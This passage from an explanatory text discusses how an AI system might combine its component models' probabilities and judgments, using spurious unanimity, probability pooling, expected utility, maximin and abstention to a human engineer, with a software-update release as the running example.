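These results are less worrying if a group need not respect every unanimous preference, as Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. Suppose everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hope to end the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to do so. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. They agree on the bridge because they disagree about both its effects and the value of those effects.

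Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an official no reason to build the bridge. The fact that people prefer something is not enough to justify a decision, since they may have overlooked important consequences. The official must therefore rely on the people's own reasons, which conflict. Mongin concludes only that the official would have to side with one group's reasons to approve the bridge, not that the official should reject it.

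*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may both welcome a two-thirds majority rule because each camp believes it has the support of more than two thirds of the voters, although at most one camp can be right.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, propose that a group follow a unanimous preference only when all members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. This makes it possible again to combine everyone's views, and they prove that the group's probabilities and utilities must then each be a linear combination of the members' own. Their example is a duel in which each man values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight. With averaged probabilities and utilities, the duel is worth −2, so the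 group would choose not to fight.

Other proposals set different conditions for when unanimity counts. Metschl explains that Isaac Levi would count only preferences that each member would keep after adopting any other member's probabilities. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) describes another proposal, in which unanimity counts only if everyone would benefit under some single probability distribution. Neither proposal would require the system to act in the two-component example, because component 1 prefers acting to the safe option only if the state's probability is above 0.6, and component 2 only if it is below 0.4.

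Metschl objects that people might insist on a unanimous choice even if they know their reasons conflict, and that it is unclear when a planner may overrule them. Nehring's argument about shared responsibility suggests that this objection is strong for people choosing for themselves but much weaker for models that check a software update.

### Shared beliefs that hide a conflict

Agreement on both values and probabilities can also be misleading. Mongin and Pivato describe a deck of cards with one joker. Alice and Bob would both rather bet that a randomly drawn card is not the joker than bet that it is. Alice then learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns that it is not from a red suit. Each still gives the joker a probability of only 0.04, so both keep their preference. But together, the two facts imply that the card is the joker. The group would choose the losing bet under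 the condition that Gilboa and colleagues propose, because Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of winning.

Mongin gives a related example that suggests a remedy. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and keep its colour secret. Nearly all the balls are black. Both then say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer can conclude that the number is two. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too and will change their minds. Letting components see one another's outputs before they give a final answer can therefore make their agreement more meaningful, provided they draw the right conclusions from those outputs.

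The software update has the same problem. All three models gave the same low probability that the release was justified, but only because each rejected a different premise. If they all use the company's values, they agree on everything that directly affects the decision. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) calls such cases indirectly spurious and would require a group to respect unanimity only when its members have identical probabilities for everything. The three models disagree about the premises, so this condition would let a system override them.

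### Choices that stay stable as evidence arrives

Dietrich also requires that when all members learn the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that fact. If small changes in the members' preferences must also have only small effects on the group's, the only remaining rules average utilities linearly and, like the logarithmic pool, average probabilities geometrically. The proof assumes that there is at least one state nobody rules out, and it does not cover problems with exactly two states.

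Dietrich illustrates the difference with another duel. Both men value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. The second man may have a superior weapon, but both men then learn that he does not.

| Way of averaging probabilities | Expected utility of the duel before | After, if the group updates its old view | After, if the group averages the men's new views |
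| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A group that averages its members' probabilities linearly may plan to fight if it learns that the weapons are equal, then abandon the plan after learning that they are. Geometric averaging avoids such reversals, which is useful for a system that plans in advance.

Despite this stability, Dietrich's rule can violate the condition of Gilboa and colleagues. In the earlier bet, both sub-agents agreed on the probability of winning, yet their logarithmic pool led to a refusal. As with any logarithmic pool, the result can also depend on how finely the developer divides the possible states. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities often change too when they consider finer possibilities, so linear averaging is less stable in practice than it seems.

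### Components that reserve judgment

A component may be unable to tell which of two options is better. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, represent its beliefs by a set of probabilities. The component judges one option to be at least as good as another only if every probability in the set supports this. They then examine the seemingly harmless principle that a group should not judge X to be at least as good as Y if no member does.

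In their example, Ann and Bob compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann in state A and −70 in state B, while for Bob the values are reversed. Both consider any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. The reform's expected value is 10 for Ann if that probability is 0.8, and 10 for Bob if it is 0.2, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good. But the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so a group that averages utilities must prefer the status quo, which violates the principle.

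Kurata and Nakamura prove that this conflict is general if members' values are sufficiently diverse. A group that follows the principle can give weight to several members' values only if those members share a single, precise probability distribution. Otherwise, the group must adopt one member's values, even if everyone considers the same set of probabilities plausible. They trace the conflict to spurious unanimity, since Ann and Bob both have doubts about the status quo but for opposite reasons.

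The proposed repair is to apply the principle only when members agree on the values of the relevant outcomes. Suppose both politicians value the reform at 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if A's probability is at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob considers 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. Neither can approve the reform, so the group may not approve it by adopting Ann's highest figure. In general, if we pick one plausible probability from each member, the group must treat some weighted average of those probabilities as plausible.

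Even this version is too strict for some ensembles. Suppose the prior probability of A is 0.5 and two components each raise it to 0.69 using independent evidence. Neither would approve the reform, but their combined evidence raises the probability to about 0.83, which is enough to justify it. The principle suits components that interpret the same evidence better than components that each have separate evidence.

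The principle also cannot guide every choice. If no component can rank two options, then under it the system cannot rank either as at least as good as the other, so a system that has to act needs another policy for choosing between them.

### Maximising expected utility for the software update

Suppose releasing a sound update gains the company 10, releasing a faulty one costs it 20, and withholding an update is worth 0. For a cost of 2, an engineer can find out for certain whether the update is sound, and the company will then release it only if it is. If $p$ is the probability that all three premises hold, the expected utilities are

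$$\text{release: } 30p - 20, \qquad \text{check: } 10p - 2, \qquad \text{withhold: } 0.$$

Withholding is best if $p$ is below 0.2, releasing if it is above 0.9, and checking in between. The value of $p$ depends on how the system combines the models' probabilities.

| Method | $p$ | Release | Check | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.08 | −17.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | −10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
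| Multiplying independent evidence | 0.73 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 0 |

Each model's own calculation matches the first row, so every model would withhold the update. If the models have independent evidence, the system should have the engineer check the update, even though no model would. If no engineer were available, the system should release it. With the stronger objections considered earlier, $p$ falls to about 0.09, and the system should withhold the update.

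This policy makes the best use of accurate probabilities, but it requires utilities for every outcome, a joint distribution over the premises, and an estimate of how far the models' evidence overlaps. If the system underestimates the overlap, for example by treating copies of one model as independent, it may skip a check that it should have run.

A rough estimate of $p$ is sometimes enough to choose an action. If the system has only a probability of 0.8 for each premise, $p$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Checking is the best option throughout this range, so the system doesn't need the joint distribution. If no engineer were available to check, the system would need it, because releasing the update could be worth anything from −8 to 4.

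### Acting on one consistent set of statements

A system can instead settle on a consistent set of accepted statements and act as if they were all true. This requires only the models' verdicts, the release rule and a voting method. An engineer can easily follow the reasoning, and later steps can rely on the same statements without contradiction.

Premise-based voting releases the update, while the distance-based rule withholds it. Neither method accounts for the losses. If the loss from releasing a faulty update were 2,000 instead of 20, premise-based voting would still release it.

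The policy also rules out compromises. If the update is certainly sound, releasing it is better than paying for a check, and if it is certainly faulty, withholding it is better. A system that treats either case as settled will therefore never call the engineer. It will also never send the van along the main road, because in each state one of the short cuts is better.

A developer can reduce both problems by applying thresholds to the conclusion's probability and setting them according to the losses. The system would accept "the update is sound" if its probability is above 0.9, reject it if the probability is below 0.2, and otherwise call the engineer. It would make the same choices as a system that maximises expected utility, but it would need the same probability to do so. The thresholds would suit only this decision, so another program that reused the stored verdict for a decision with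 higher stakes could rely on a statement that isn't probable enough.

### Choosing the best worst case

A cautious system can choose the option whose worst result is best. For the van, the worst result is 0 on either short cut and 8 on the main road, so the system chooses the main road without needing any probabilities. For the software update, the worst results are −20 for releasing, −2 for checking and 0 for withholding. The system would therefore withhold every update, however good the evidence for it.

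Using a set of plausible probabilities makes the policy less extreme. The system calculates each option's lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the highest result. Kurata and Nakamura mention this rule as a way to get a complete ranking when some comparisons remain undecided. If the set contains only values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8, the lowest expected utility of checking is 2, and the system checks. If the set also contains the linear pool's 0.08, that minimum falls to −1.2, and the system withholds the update.

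One component that is far too pessimistic can therefore determine the result. The developer has to decide which probabilities are plausible enough to include, and that decision can matter as much as choosing weights for a pool. The policy makes most sense when a bad outcome would be disastrous and the components' reliability is largely unknown.

Another version is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the actual state. The greatest possible regret is 20 for releasing, 10 for withholding and 2 for checking, so the system would check every update. This avoids the extreme caution of the first version but still ignores how probable a fault is.

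### Abstaining when components conflict

A system can also hand the case to an engineer or use a safe default when its components disagree. This requires a definition of conflict and a fallback, but no probabilities. Calling the engineer is a good fallback for the software update at any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.9.

Whether a system detects a conflict depends on how it defines one. All three models reject the release and recommend withholding the update, so a system that compares only their conclusions or recommended actions will find no conflict and withhold it. A system that compares their verdicts on the premises will find three conflicts and call the engineer.

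A sensitive definition triggers the fallback often. Suppose three models judge each premise correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on a given premise with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, and on all three premises with probability $0.73^3$, or about 0.39. The company would pay for a check on about 61% of updates. If the fallback withheld updates instead, the company would release only about 39% of sound updates.

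Abstaining also does not protect against shared mistakes. The nine judges in the earlier study were sometimes unanimously wrong, and a system that abstained only when they disagreed would have accepted those errors. A developer can look for such cases by also having a person review a random sample of unanimous decisions.

Finally, the fallback has to work in the time available. A software company can usually delay an update by a day, but when a car is about to hit something, there is no time to resolve conflicts between its components. In the Tempe crash, the fallback was an operator who was not watching the road.
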